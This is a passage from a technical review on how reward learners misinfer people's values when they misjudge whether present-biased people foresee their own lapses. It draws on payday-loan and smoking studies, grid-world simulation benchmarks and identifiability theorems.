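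A partially naive person can easily end up in this position. In the gym with quasi-hyperbolic weights and β = 0.5, exercising is worth −1 at the door, so only a penalty above 1 would make the person go in. Someone with β̂ = 0.52 expects it to be worth −0.4 and thinks a penalty of 0.5 will be enough. They sign the commitment, go home anyway and incur the penalty. A learner that assumed anyone who signs is sophisticated would have to infer that exercise is worth at least 31 to them and that going home was a slip. This is nearly the same error it made about the unused membership.

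People may also commit themselves against a temptation they expect to resist. Dean describes an experiment by Séverine Toussaert in which 120 participants did a dull task for money and could give up part of their pay to read a story about an extraordinary event in another participant's life. Before starting, 43 of them said they would rather have no access to the story than have the choice, and would rather have the choice than have to read it. Only one of those 43 thought they were likely to read it if they could. They apparently wanted to avoid the strain of resisting, which is the motive in Peysakhovich's model of walkers who stay well away from the donut. The β and β̂ model doesn't include that strain, so a learner built on it would infer that all 43 expected to give in.

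*Conquering the inner couch potato* compared two models of why laboratory participants committed themselves in advance to options that required effort or waiting. The model in which participants were trying to raise their own motivation fitted their choices better than the one in which they were guarding against an expected failure of willpower.

People's decisions about whether to sign up for a commitment seem to become more informative with practice. Dean also reports an experiment by Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan with 102 data-entry workers in Mysore, India, whose output rose as the weekly payday approached. In some weeks, workers could set a target and receive half pay if they missed it, with no bonus for reaching it. They chose such a target 36 percent of the time. Workers whose output depended most on payday were more likely to choose one, but according to Carrera and colleagues, this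 link appeared only after workers had faced the choice repeatedly. This is a reason for a reward learner to give more weight to a worker's tenth decision about a target than to the first.

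## Payday borrowers who predict their own borrowing correctly

Accepting a commitment is weak evidence that people foresee their present bias, so a learner might do better to ask them what they will do and compare the answer with what they do. If someone had asked Alice at the corner where she would eat, she would have named the café, and her donut would have shown that she was naive. Beth would also have named the café, and she would have been right.

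Sophisticated people and people with no present bias both predict their own behavior correctly, so researchers also measure the bias itself, usually by comparing what people choose in advance with what they choose on the day.

### Typing for pay that comes later

Augenblick and Rabin (2019) studied 100 participants over seven weeks in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*. Participants chose how many tedious transcription tasks to do immediately and how many to do on later dates, at various wages. They also predicted their own later choices.

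The wages let us convert a shortfall in work into a value of β. The pay always came after the work. When people choose in advance, both are in the future, so they discount both by β and it doesn't affect their choice. When they choose on the day, they count the effort in full and discount only the pay. With β = 0.83, a wage of 20 cents a task then motivates them only as much as 16.6 cents would have in advance.

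Participants chose 10 to 12 percent fewer tasks for the present than for any future date, which gave an estimated β of 0.83. They mostly failed to predict this drop. Augenblick and Rabin estimate that people understood at most 24 percent of their present bias, which puts β̂ at about 0.96 or higher. The experimenters also reminded participants of their predictions before the final choice. This should have encouraged people to stick to them, so it probably made them look more sophisticated than they were.

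Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) found more awareness in *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*, a similar three-day study that estimated present bias separately for work and for pay. Their 80 participants chose about 4.2 more transcription tasks for a future day than for the present and predicted a difference of 3.1, roughly three-quarters of the actual gap. For work, the estimates of β ranged from 0.70 to 0.79 and those of β̂ from 0.80 to 0.88.

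### Borrowers who expect to borrow again

A payday loan is a small loan due on the borrower's next payday, typically with $15 in interest for every $100 borrowed for two weeks. Many borrowers repay and immediately borrow the same amount again, so they get frequent and expensive feedback on their own behaviour. By contrast, typing strings of characters is new to most people, and they have little reason to learn how they behave when they do it.

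For *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?* (2021), Allcott, Kim and colleagues surveyed customers at 41 payday loan shops in Indiana in early 2019. The analysis covers 1,205 people, fewer than a tenth of those who took out loans on the survey days. Each estimated the probability that they would take out another payday loan within eight weeks, and a statewide database showed whether they did.

On average, borrowers predicted a 70 percent chance that they would borrow again. In the control group, which received no reward, 74 percent did. People who had taken out at most three loans in the previous six months underestimated their borrowing by 20 percentage points, while more experienced borrowers were about right on average. Allcott and colleagues had asked 103 experts to guess the result, and the experts' average guess was that borrowers would underestimate their borrowing by 30 percentage points.

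To estimate β̂, the survey offered borrowers $100 for staying out of payday debt for the eight weeks. Borrowers expected the reward to reduce their chance of borrowing from 70 to 50 percent. The offer is worth about $40 to a risk-neutral borrower without present bias. Such a borrower already had a 30 percent chance of staying out of debt, which makes the offer worth at least $30. In another 20 percent of cases, the borrower would avoid debt because of the reward but give up a loan they wanted, so only about half of the money is a gain, which adds $10.

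On average, borrowers valued the offer at $52. The extra $12 suggests that they wanted to restrain their later selves. The average debt was about $427 including the fee. Adding half the reward, as in the model, gives about $477 at stake in each loan avoided. A borrower who expects their later self to undervalue this amount by a share of 1 − β̂ gains 0.2 × 477 × (1 − β̂) dollars from the restraint. Setting that equal to 12 gives β̂ = 0.87.

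The forecast error then gives β. Borrowers expected $100 to change their borrowing by 20 points, so an error of 4 points corresponds to $20, or about 5 percent of the debt. β is therefore 0.83, about 5 percent below β̂.

The estimates differ by experience and by how much the borrowers are assumed to dislike risk:

| Loans in the past six months | Attitude to risk | β̂ | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | neutral | 0.92 | 0.73 |
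| 4 or more | neutral | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 0 to 3 | averse | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| 4 or more | averse | 0.75 | 0.75 |

On either assumption, experienced borrowers seem to be fully sophisticated. In Allcott and colleagues' model, a ban on payday loans makes borrowers worse off, largely because people who foresee the cost of repaying mostly take out loans that are worth it.

### How a smoker learns to forecast without learning about the bias

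*Misinterpreting Yourself* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2025) argues that people can predict their own behavior correctly while still misjudging their present bias. The paper calls this apparent sophistication. For example, someone who keeps smoking more than they expected, but is sure that they care about the future, may explain their smoking by deciding that it helps them concentrate. They then correctly expect to smoke a lot.

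In the simplest version of the model, people remember what they did but not exactly how they felt at the time. Their belief about their own β is fixed and too high, but they otherwise reason correctly.

Suppose that on an average day a smoker's first cigarette brings a benefit of about 15, each further one brings 1 less, and every cigarette does 10 units of harm later. The smoker's β is 0.5, so they stop after 10 cigarettes, when the benefit of another falls to 5. But their β̂ is 0.8, so they expect to stop after 7, when it falls to 8. Without present bias they would smoke 5.

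The smoker now has to explain the 3 extra cigarettes. Since they don't doubt their β̂, they conclude that the benefit must start at 18, not 15. This belief affects what they do next. Suppose that half of their judgement on any day comes from their general belief about smoking and half from how that day feels. Believing in a benefit of 18, they smoke 11.5 cigarettes a day, which again is more than they can explain, so they raise their estimate further. The process settles when they believe that the benefit starts at 21:

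- what they smoke: ½ × 21 + ½ × 15 − 0.5 × 10 = 13
- what they predict: 21 − 0.8 × 10 = 13

In general, with κ for the later harm and l for the weight on the general belief, the smoker ends up believing that

benefit = true benefit + (β̂ − β) × κ/(1 − l)

which here is 15 + 0.3 × 10/0.5 = 21. The daily feelings still average 15, so a smoker who could recall them exactly would see that 21 was too high. Forgetting isn't the only way to reach this result, though. Heidhues and colleagues point out that people would behave in much the same way if they felt the urge to smoke but never knew the precise reasons for it. In that case, even remembering how satisfying their smoking had been would not correct the belief.

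The false belief also makes the smoker worse off. The apparently sophisticated smoker smokes 13 cigarettes a day, for a long-run value of −19.5, whereas a truly sophisticated person with the same β would smoke 10, for a long-run value of 0. Heidhues and colleagues prove that such learning always leaves the person worse off when the uncertainty is about how much of something to do. For an activity with later benefits, such as exercise, the person comes to exaggerate how unpleasant it is and does even less of it. When the uncertainty is about timing, such as whether to work now or later, the false belief can help or harm.

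A smoker could also explain the extra cigarettes by doubting the harm. If the harm is the uncertain part of the model, a person with the same β, β̂ and l would come to believe that smoking does only 39 percent of its actual harm.

### A warning that works less well than the smoker expects

The smoker's forecasts are right only while nothing changes. Suppose they come to believe that each cigarette does 15 units of harm instead of 10. They still think they give later harm a weight of 0.8, so they expect to cut down by 0.8 × 5 = 4 cigarettes, from 13 to 9. They actually give it a weight of 0.5, so they cut down by 2.5, to 10.5.

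They then have to explain this disappointment too, so their belief about the benefit rises from 21 to 24, and their smoking goes back up to 12 a day. A sophisticated smoker would correctly predict a drop from 10 to 7.5 and stay at 7.5.

Heidhues and colleagues see a possible sign of such a rebound in estimates of how much smokers value their own lives. Estimates based on smokers' long-run response to health information range from $0.46 million to $2.44 million, while one based on the risks smokers accept at work is $7.32 million. The estimates also differ in method and data, so the gap is only suggestive.

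The errors should also return in a new setting. Someone may learn that they can't keep to their current diet, blame the cravings it causes, and expect to do better on the next one. A person who had learned their true β would apply that knowledge to the next diet too.

### Rereading the payday loans

Heidhues and colleagues argue that their model explains the experienced borrowers better than true sophistication does. If people learned about their bias, β̂ should fall with experience to the true β, which means from 0.92 to 0.73 in the estimates that assume risk neutrality. If borrowers became apparently sophisticated, β̂ should stay at 0.92 and the measured β should rise to match it. For experienced borrowers, both measures are 0.86, which is closer to 0.92 than to 0.73.

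This evidence depends heavily on the assumption about risk, and Allcott and colleagues call the risk-neutral case unrealistic. Their borrowers valued an even chance of winning $100 at only $42. With risk aversion, inexperienced borrowers have a β̂ of 0.78 and a β of 0.70. Experienced borrowers have 0.75 for both, roughly midway between those two values. The 95 percent interval for the inexperienced group's β runs from 0.52 to 0.75, so these figures give little reason to prefer either account.

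The comparison is also between different people, not the same people before and after they gained experience. Borrowers with an especially low β may have found that the loans left them worse off and stopped borrowing. Or people may have known about their bias all along and learned only how hard repayment would be.

The $100 reward is a more direct test because it changed the borrowers' incentives. They expected the reward to reduce their borrowing by 20 percentage points, but the actual reduction was only about 4. Experienced borrowers also misjudged the reward's effect, although they predicted their ordinary borrowing well. Heidhues and colleagues predict this combination, which is hard to explain if borrowers simply know themselves.

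But the error is far too large for Allcott and colleagues' simplest model, in which the predicted response exceeds the actual one by a factor of β̂/β. With β̂ = 0.92 and β = 0.73, a predicted drop of 20 points should have come with an actual drop of about 16. Something else must explain most of the gap, and they suggest that borrowers forgot about the reward or underestimated how much their finances would vary. Forgetting seems plausible, because only 44 percent of people who earned the $100 gift card claimed it, while 76 percent of the $10 cards for taking part were claimed soon after the survey.

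Heidhues and colleagues also cite research finding that smokers are more likely than ex-smokers to think that smoking is enjoyable or helps them relax, socialise or concentrate. Smokers also tend to think that its risks don't apply to them or that other activities are just as dangerous, and people who hold one of these beliefs are more likely to hold the others. A shared need to explain the same habit would explain why the beliefs go together, which they would have little reason to do if people had drawn each one separately from evidence. But that need may not come from misjudged present bias, and smokers may differ from ex-smokers partly because people who enjoy smoking more are presumably less likely to quit.

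The theory better fits the broader pattern in the literature, in which people quickly learn to predict themselves in some familiar settings but remain naive in unfamiliar ones. If they were learning their own β, adults should have a fair idea of it before they enter a laboratory. Allcott and colleagues explain the pattern more simply. They suggest that what people learn is tied to its context, and that they learn best where stakes are high and feedback is clear. Both accounts imply that a good forecast about loans is little evidence of self-knowledge elsewhere.

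No experiment has yet tested for apparent sophistication directly. The idea also assumes, questionably, that people remember their past behaviour accurately. *Remembering past present biases* (Bakó, Ertl and Kiss, 2026) found that present-biased participants recalled fewer of their earlier choices than time-consistent ones. Corvinus University of Budapest's summary of the research, *We misremember our past decisions to seem more disciplined* (2026), reports that they were also more likely to remember those choices as more patient than they had been. Someone who forgets their lapses has nothing to explain, so they would probably keep making bad forecasts instead of inventing a benefit. This may matter less for borrowers than for smokers, because loans leave records.

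McGranaghan, O'Donoghue and Sprenger (2026), in *Forward and Backward Naivete in Unpleasant Tasks*, have registered an experiment on whether people recognise how present bias affected their past behaviour. If people do, the theory is much weaker, because it assumes they attribute that behaviour to something else.

### The benefit that the learner takes for a taste

Suppose a reward learner gives the smoker the forecast test. The smoker predicts 13 cigarettes a day and smokes 13, so the learner classifies them as sophisticated.

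To estimate β, the learner asks the smoker in advance what they would give up to smoke one cigarette fewer. The smoker thinks the last cigarette brings a benefit of 21 − 13 = 8 and does 10 units of harm, so they offer 2. The learner correctly infers that β̂ = 0.8 and, because the forecast was accurate, sets β to 0.8 too. With that β, someone would smoke 13 cigarettes only if the benefit started at 21, so the learner records the smoker's excuse as a taste.

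| | Truth | Learner's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Benefit of the first cigarette | 15 | 21 |
| Best number of cigarettes a day | 5 | 11 |
| Long-run value of smoking 13 a day | −19.5 | 58.5 |
| Value of smoking one fewer | 8 | 2 |

To fix this, a learner would need to know β and also allow for false beliefs about how rewarding something is. If it knew the true value of 0.5 but assumed that the smoker was right about cigarettes, it would still infer a benefit of 18. Evans and colleagues' learner allows for false beliefs about facts, such as whether a shop is open. A person can check that by going to the shop, but a smoker has no such simple way to find out how much a cigarette helps.

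Heidhues and colleagues prove that even an observer with unlimited data on behaviour, forecasts and willingness to pay would find nothing wrong with this conclusion. The same observer would have judged the smoker correctly at the start, when the smoker predicted 7 cigarettes and smoked 10. Practice hides the bias here, although it seemed to make the Mysore workers' decisions about targets more informative. A learner that gave more weight to recent forecasts would therefore replace a correct estimate with a wrong one.

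A reward learner would learn more by asking how a smoker would respond to a change, such as a new health warning, and then checking whether the prediction was right. It could also ask someone else, since participants in *Asymmetric Naïveté* judged other people's present bias much better than their own. Participants with a larger gap between the two judgements also tended to be more optimistic about their own enjoyment of the task and their own available time, relative to other people's. So a person's forecast about themselves can be wrong for several reasons at once, and an outsider may avoid some of those errors.

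A friend who judged the smoker's β correctly would expect the health warning to cut the smoker's consumption by 2.5 cigarettes a day, which is correct, while the smoker expects a cut of 4. But if the friend also knew the true benefit of smoking, and not what the smoker had come to believe about it, they would have predicted 10 cigarettes a day before the warning instead of 13. The friend would then do worse than the smoker on the ordinary forecast test.

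## Tests of reward learners on simulated present-biased people

Nobody knows what a cigarette is worth to a smoker, perhaps not even the smoker, so nobody can check a learner's estimate of it. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) raise this problem in *Human irrationality* for any data set that pairs people's behaviour with their rewards, because the experimenters must infer those rewards from what people do or say. If the experimenters misjudge people's biases, they will get the rewards wrong.

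Simulation lets a researcher test a reward learner against known rewards. The researcher chooses the rewards, programs a simulated person with present bias to act on them, shows the learner the resulting behaviour, and compares the rewards it infers with the chosen ones.

### Naive and sophisticated walkers on a grid

In 2019, Rohin Shah and three colleagues ran such a test for *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. Their simulated people walked around random grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a reward or a penalty. Some walkers were naive or sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, while others had a different bias or none. Each type had a noiseless version and a noisy one that used softmax choice. The learner received 8,000 demonstrations from one type of walker, and each demonstration showed what the walker would do from every square of a grid.

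The learner relied on a neural network that imitated planning. Given a grid and a set of rewards, the network output a probability for each move, and the learner adjusted the rewards until these probabilities matched the walker's behaviour. Shah and colleagues trained one network to plan like someone who makes no mistakes and another to plan like an unbiased person with softmax noise. They trained a third on the walkers' behaviour in 7,000 grids with known rewards, and the learner then inferred the rewards in the other 1,000.

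Each learner's score was the true reward earned by the best route for its inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Walker | Network assumes no mistakes | Network assumes softmax noise, no bias | Network learned from the same type of walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased, noiseless | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 |
| Naive, noiseless | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 |
| Sophisticated, noiseless | 87.5 | 77.1 | 91.8 |
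| Unbiased, noisy | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 |
| Naive, noisy | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 |
| Sophisticated, noisy | 51.5 | 74.5 | 98.8 |

Most of the loss in the first column comes from the network, which plans only approximately. A learner that assumes the walker makes no mistakes loses about 13 percent of the reward with the noiseless naive and sophisticated walkers, and just as much with the unbiased walker, for whom the assumption is true. When Shah and colleagues replaced the network with an exact planning calculation, the scores rose to 98 percent for the unbiased walker, 96 for the naive one and 97 for the sophisticated one. Present bias therefore lowered this learner's score by only one or two points.

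Noise explains the much lower scores further down the column. The learner earned about half the reward when it learned from noisy present-biased walkers, but only 8.5 percent when it learned from the noisy unbiased one.

The second column is a fairer measure of how much ignoring present bias lowers the score when people also make random mistakes. For the noisy unbiased walker, the softmax assumption is correct, and the learner earned 90.7 percent. For the noisy naive and sophisticated walkers, the learner modeled the noise correctly and left out only the bias, and its score was 13 and 16 points lower, respectively.

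### Why finding one square is enough

A walker in these grids can go to the best square and stay there, collecting its reward at every step. Shah and colleagues suggest that this is why a learner that assumes walkers make no mistakes does well with noiseless walkers. As long as the walker eventually reaches the best square, the learner can identify it, and knowing that square is enough to earn nearly all the reward, even if the learner misjudges the other six.

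On the small street, the learner that mistook a naive walker for a sophisticated one would get a perfect score on such a test. It gave the café's true value of 8 a probability of only 0.5%, but its average estimate was about 1.3, still above the donut's long-run value of 0. A planner using that estimate would send the walker past the donut shop to the café, which is the best possible outcome. The error would show only in a choice that depends on how much the café is worth. For example, if lunch there cost an extra 3, the planner would wrongly skip it.

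Accuracy at predicting behaviour is also an unreliable test of whether a learner has inferred the right rewards. Shah and colleagues also moved the walls, kept the rewards the same and checked how often each learner predicted the walker's next move. The best predictor of the noiseless naive walker got 71 percent of moves right. It had learned the planner and the rewards together from scratch, without assuming that the walker planned well, and the rewards it inferred earned less than 3 percent of the maximum. The exact planner, which earned 96 percent, predicted only 25 percent of moves. High accuracy is difficult because several moves are often equally good, but that can't explain why the learner with nearly worthless rewards predicted best.

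### Learning from labelled examples

The 2019 paper concluded that learning people's biases from data helps, but that a neural planner's errors outweigh the gains. That conclusion no longer holds on the paper's own benchmark. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reran the test with a network that skips the planning step and infers rewards directly from behaviour, after training on 5,000 examples of behaviour paired with rewards. The network came close to the maximum score for every type of walker, and it matched or beat the 2019 method in every condition.

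The same approach can handle much stranger errors with little harm, if the errors are consistent and the learner has seen enough labelled examples of them. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm circled the mirror image of its goal, and the learner still inferred rewards nearly as useful as the true ones. A robot trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.93 for closeness to the goal, compared with 0.96 for one trained on the true rewards.

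Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, their method draws the best conclusions the behaviour allows. The proof assumes that behaviour in training and in use comes from the same distribution. If a learner had trained only on arms that circle the goal's mirror image, and someone then pointed directly at the goal, it would infer a goal on the wrong side. Training on naive people and then observing sophisticated ones breaks the same assumption. The method also needs behaviour with known rewards, which researchers lack for real-life temptations.

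### Getting the bias roughly right

Chan and colleagues used exact Bayesian inference instead of a neural planner. Their main simulations used small random worlds with ten situations, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. They measured the probability the learner gave to the true reward function after watching up to 30 steps. A learner that ignored the behaviour would stay at its prior of 1 in 64.

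In tests, a learner that treats a systematically biased person as merely noisy can end up with a worse estimate of their rewards than its prior. For instance, someone who looks only four steps ahead may head for a small reward nearby because they can't see a larger one further off. A softmax learner infers that the small reward is almost as good as the large one.

A rough model of the bias is often enough to avoid most of this damage. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias with the wrong strength did much better than one that assumed only noise. Assuming a related kind of short-sightedness also helped. Learners that assumed steep exponential discounting when the simulated people actually planned only a few steps ahead, or the reverse, did better than learners that assumed only softmax noise.

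Of the errors Chan and colleagues studied, these mix-ups are the closest to a mistake about awareness, and the street examples partly agree with their results. For the naive walker, the learner that assumed sophistication gave the truth a probability of 0.5 percent, whereas one that ignored present bias would have given it less than one in a million. For Beth, who did not dislike the street, the learner that assumed naivety gave the truth 8 percent, against about 1 percent for one that ignored her bias. But both learners that misjudged awareness would have done better to keep their priors. Someone who plans a few steps ahead and someone who discounts steeply will often make the same choices, while naive and sophisticated people can make opposite ones.

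The paper does include hyperbolic discounting, but in a form that leaves no room for awareness. If r is the next reward and V the value of the situation that follows, its simulated person values an action at the average of

(r + V)/(1 + kV)

This formula has no term for delay, unlike the recursion that Evans and colleagues use. The simulated person values each situation the same however far off it is and never changes plans on reaching it, so they have no change of plan to foresee or overlook.

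Chan and colleagues also found that a biased person can reveal more than an unbiased one if the learner has the right model. In their driving simulation, the learner had to identify the true reward setting among four. It typically gave that setting a probability of 50 percent when drivers planned three steps ahead, but only 25 percent, no better than a guess, when they planned seven. Similarly, in the street example, an unbiased walker takes the direct route to the café whenever the café is worth more than 0 to them, whereas Beth's detour narrows down its value for a learner that correctly models her as sophisticated.

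### When small errors stay small

No model of people will be exactly right. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, first prove that even a nearly correct model can lead to very inaccurate rewards. For any record of choices from a continuous range of actions, and any assumed model, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose rewards are far from the ones the learner infers. In the proof, this person departs from the model only in very narrow bands around the recorded actions, a coincidence that Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

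Their second theorem is more encouraging. Under certain conditions,

expected squared error in the rewards ≤ (2/c) × model error

The model error measures how far the assumed choice probabilities are from the real ones, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over the situations the person encounters. The constant c comes from the main condition, strong log-concavity, which requires the logarithm of each choice probability to curve downwards by at least an amount set by c as the rewards change. Roughly, if an action becomes less likely to be chosen as a reward rises, it must not become more likely again as the reward rises further.

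A sophisticated walker on the small street violates that condition. As the café's value rises from 0 to 12, the probability that they take the street falls from 88 percent to less than 1 percent, then climbs back to 64 percent once they trust themselves to walk past the donut shop. Hong and colleagues give a similar exception on a nine-square grid, though they expect many natural biases to satisfy the condition. Their guarantee doesn't cover a learner that assumes this walker is sophisticated.

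In this example, a mistake about awareness produces a large model error. With the café worth 8, a naive walker takes the street 88 percent of the time, while the sophisticated model predicts less than 1 percent. Even a slight error in β̂ can have this effect. If the walker's forecasts leave out slips, the probability of taking the street jumps from under 1 percent to 88 percent as β̂ rises past 5/9. Hong and colleagues prove that no such jump can happen for the form of short-sightedness they analyse, because the model error grows at most in proportion to the error in the discount factor. But they represent short-sightedness as a lower exponential discount factor, and exponential discounters don't have changes of mind to foresee.

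Their experiments include ten real volunteers, who played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's position from a program trained to imitate the volunteers, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers shifted the learner's model of the player from a near-perfect pilot towards the imitation of the volunteers, the learner located the pad more accurately. Because the game sets the goal, the researchers knew the right answer without having to simulate the players. This would be harder to do for temptation, because an experimenter can't set how much someone wants a donut.

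### The missing cross-test

None of these studies trains a learner on one type of awareness and tests it on the other. The network in the last column of the table was trained and tested on the same type of walker, either naive or sophisticated. Its high scores show that a learner can handle either type when it has examples of that type. *Investigating Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Human Behavior* (Zatezalo, 2023), a bachelor's thesis, also simulated both types but gave both to a learner that assumed only noise. A brief search of machine-learning papers from 2025 and 2026 found no such test either, though it did not cover economics.

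Some recent work improves the model of how people plan without addressing awareness. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, infer how far ahead people look and let the distance vary with the situation. They used data from 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking on a simulated highway. Their learner predicted participants' actions with 65 percent accuracy in the road task and 72 percent in the highway task, compared with 55 and 63 percent for a standard learner. The two learners inferred consistent rewards, so the gain seems to come mostly from modeling planning better. Nobody knows the participants' true rewards, and the 2019 grids showed that predictive accuracy can be a poor guide to true rewards.

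A cross-test would take little new work, because Shah and colleagues have published their code, which already contains both kinds of walker. Someone could train the network on 7,000 grids with naive walkers, have the learner infer rewards from 1,000 grids with sophisticated walkers, and then repeat the test with the two kinds swapped. Each grid should have a temptation on the way to the best square, which many random grids probably lack. The test should also compare the inferred rewards directly with the true ones, because the learner that misread the naive walker on the street would get a perfect score if it were judged only on the final route.

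## What the cases share, and which observations expose the wrong assumption

Until someone runs that cross-test, the worked examples are the best guide to the effects of misjudging awareness. The true β is 0.5 in all of them except the two gym rows, which use hyperbolic weights with k = 1.

| Behaviour | Real type | Assumed type | False conclusion | Can a wrong β absorb the error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
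| Takes the street, eats a donut | naive | sophisticated | the café is worth nothing to her | no, unless she chooses almost at random |
| Takes the detour to the café | sophisticated | naive | she dislikes the street | no |
| Writes the report on the 4th Saturday | naive | sophisticated | severe present bias, or a low value for the last film | yes, β under 0.23 |
| Writes the report on the 2nd Saturday | sophisticated | naive | the third film is worth at least 10, not 8 | no, but nearly |
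| Uses the coupon on the 1st Saturday | sophisticated | naive | severe present bias, or low values for the later films | yes, β of at most 0.23 |
| Uses the coupon on the 3rd Saturday | naive | sophisticated | the second film is worth under 4, not 5 | no, but nearly |
| Buys a gym membership, goes home | naive | sophisticated | they enjoy owning a membership | no |
| Declines the membership | sophisticated | naive | exercise does them little good | yes, k above 1.6 |
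| Smokes 13 a day, as predicted | partially naive, with a false belief | sophisticated | cigarettes are more enjoyable than they are | only in part |

### A reason the assumed type cannot have

In the first eight rows, the person acts for a reason that the assumed type never has. When the learner takes a naive person to be sophisticated, that reason is a plan that will fail. In the reverse case, it is the expectation of giving in later. The learner can't add the missing reason because its observation model is fixed. It can only adjust the rewards and β until they explain the behaviour, so it records the reason as a taste or as severe impatience. In the smoker's case, the model instead leaves out the smoker's false belief about cigarettes.

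In the small-street example, the detour is worth 3 to both walkers at the corner. The street is worth 4 to the naive walker and 0.48 to the sophisticated one, a difference of 3.52. Any liking or dislike for the street itself is felt after the corner, so β halves it, and it must be worth about 7 to make up the difference. A learner that assumes sophistication can therefore reproduce the naive walker's choices exactly by giving her a liking for the street worth 7, and one that assumes naivety can do the same for the sophisticated walker with a dislike worth 7, although neither woman has any feelings about the street. If the learner has no term for such feelings, it changes something else, such as the value of the café.

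A wrong β can compensate for the learner's mistake about awareness only if every observed choice looks like plain impatience. A low enough β explains someone who sees a film every Saturday until the report is due, uses a coupon at once, or won't pay a gym fee today, because each of them favours the present at every step. In the rows marked "no", at least one step doesn't fit. Beth accepts a cost that brings her no immediate pleasure, and the gym member pays today for a benefit two days away and then gives it up.

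### Degree matters only at a threshold

The table treats people as one type or the other, but β̂ can lie anywhere between β and 1. At the corner, a walker predicts that they will give in at the donut shop if

10 − 10β̂ > 8β̂

which means β̂ below 10/18, or about 0.56. Anyone below that takes the detour. Anyone above it walks on down the street and, with a true β of 0.5, gives in. Someone with β̂ = 0.57 therefore behaves just like someone who expects no present bias at all.

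If the walker's forecasts allow for slips, the change is less abrupt, but it still happens within a narrow range (here with α = 2, as before):

| β̂ | Probability of taking the street |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.6% |
| 0.55 | 8% |
| 0.60 | 66% |
| 0.65 | 85% |
| 0.70 | 88% |
| 1.00 | 88% |

The threshold depends on the strength of the temptation. If the café is worth V, the threshold is 10/(10 + V). With V = 4 it is 0.71, so even someone who badly underestimates their bias foresees the donut and avoids it. With V = 9.5 it is 0.51, and a slight underestimate is enough to send them down the street. Partly naive people can therefore foresee strong temptations but get caught by the ones they only just fail to resist.

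The threshold also differs by problem. It is 0.53 for the gym membership with quasi-hyperbolic weights, 0.56 for the street, and 0.62 for both the report and the coupon. Someone with β = 0.5 and β̂ = 0.6 wastes the membership and eats the donut, as a naive person would, but writes the report on the second Saturday and uses the coupon on the first, as a sophisticated person would.

This is a problem for learners that store awareness as a label, as Evans and colleagues do with their type Y. A learner that had correctly labelled this person "naive" on their walks would misinterpret their choices on Saturdays. Storing β̂ as a number would work better, because each choice then shows which side of a threshold β̂ is on. The street and the report together place it between 0.56 and 0.62.

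### A perfect fit proves little

A liking for the street fitted the naive walker's choices exactly, which is an instance of a general result. In *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025) consider a sophisticated person who makes softmax choices over a limited number of periods. They prove that, once the reward for one action in each situation is fixed at zero, exactly one set of rewards would produce any given choice probabilities for any given β and δ.

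The proof works backwards from the last period, where the odds of each choice directly give the differences in reward. In the period before, the odds give the differences in total value. The observer has already worked out the discounted future value, and subtracting it leaves that period's rewards. The same steps then apply to every earlier period.

A naive person could produce the same choice probabilities. So a learner that assumes sophistication and lets rewards vary freely can perfectly fit any naive person's behaviour in a single environment, and the fit will never reveal the wrong assumption. The donut walk looked improbable under the sophisticated model only because the learner had fixed most of the rewards.

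Economists try to address this with exclusion restrictions, assumptions that some fact affects a person's future but not today's rewards. The person's response to that fact today then shows how much weight they give the future. With two such restrictions, Abbring and colleagues narrow β and δ to a finite number of pairs. In practice the method mostly measures the product βδ. Their simulations give imprecise values for β and δ separately, because the two enter the equations in nearly interchangeable ways.

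The method also assumes sophistication, and extending it to partial naivety is hard. In 2015, Fang and Wang published a proof that such data could also reveal partial naivety, and used the model to study why women skip mammograms. Abbring and Daljord later showed that the proof was incorrect. Mahajan and colleagues have a valid result for partially naive people, but it applies only to three periods and under a particular set of restrictions.

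### What a complete record determines

Suppose the learner does assume the right type and has unlimited data. Softmax choices depend only on differences between the values of the actions available in the same situation. If every action there becomes worth 5 less, the person chooses as before. Two reward functions that differ only in this way are related by potential shaping:

Q₂(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) − Φ(s)

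Here Q(s, a) is the value of action a in situation s, including what follows, and Φ(s) is any number attached to the situation.

Skalse and Abate define two versions of potential shaping because the values it uses depend on what the person expects to do later. Naive potential shaping uses the values a naive planner would calculate, and sophisticated potential shaping uses those a sophisticated planner would calculate. Theorem 5 shows that for any rewards and any Φ, each version has a matching second set of rewards. Theorems 6 and 7 show that a complete record of a sophisticated or naive person's choices determines the rewards up to the corresponding kind of shaping, and no further.

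Their gym problem shows how much this can leave undetermined. Under all three sets of rewards below, exercising is worth −1 at the gym door, so people exercise only by mistake.

| Fee | Effort | Benefit | Value of buying to a naive person | Value of buying to a sophisticated person | Long-run value of exercising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 30 | 1 | −1 | 13 |
| 0 | 10 | 18 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
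| 1 | 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

A naive person behaves the same way under the rewards in the top two rows. A sophisticated person behaves the same way under those in the top and bottom rows, so watching that person in this gym would never reveal whether they value exercise at 13 or −1.

Theorems 8 and 9 concern using the learned rewards with a different discount function from the person's. An assistant does this if it learns from a present-biased person and then plans for their long-run value. Theorem 8 states that if two discount functions differ at some delay within the problem's horizon, there is an environment in which, for every reward function, another reward function produces the same record under the first discount function but different behaviour under the second.

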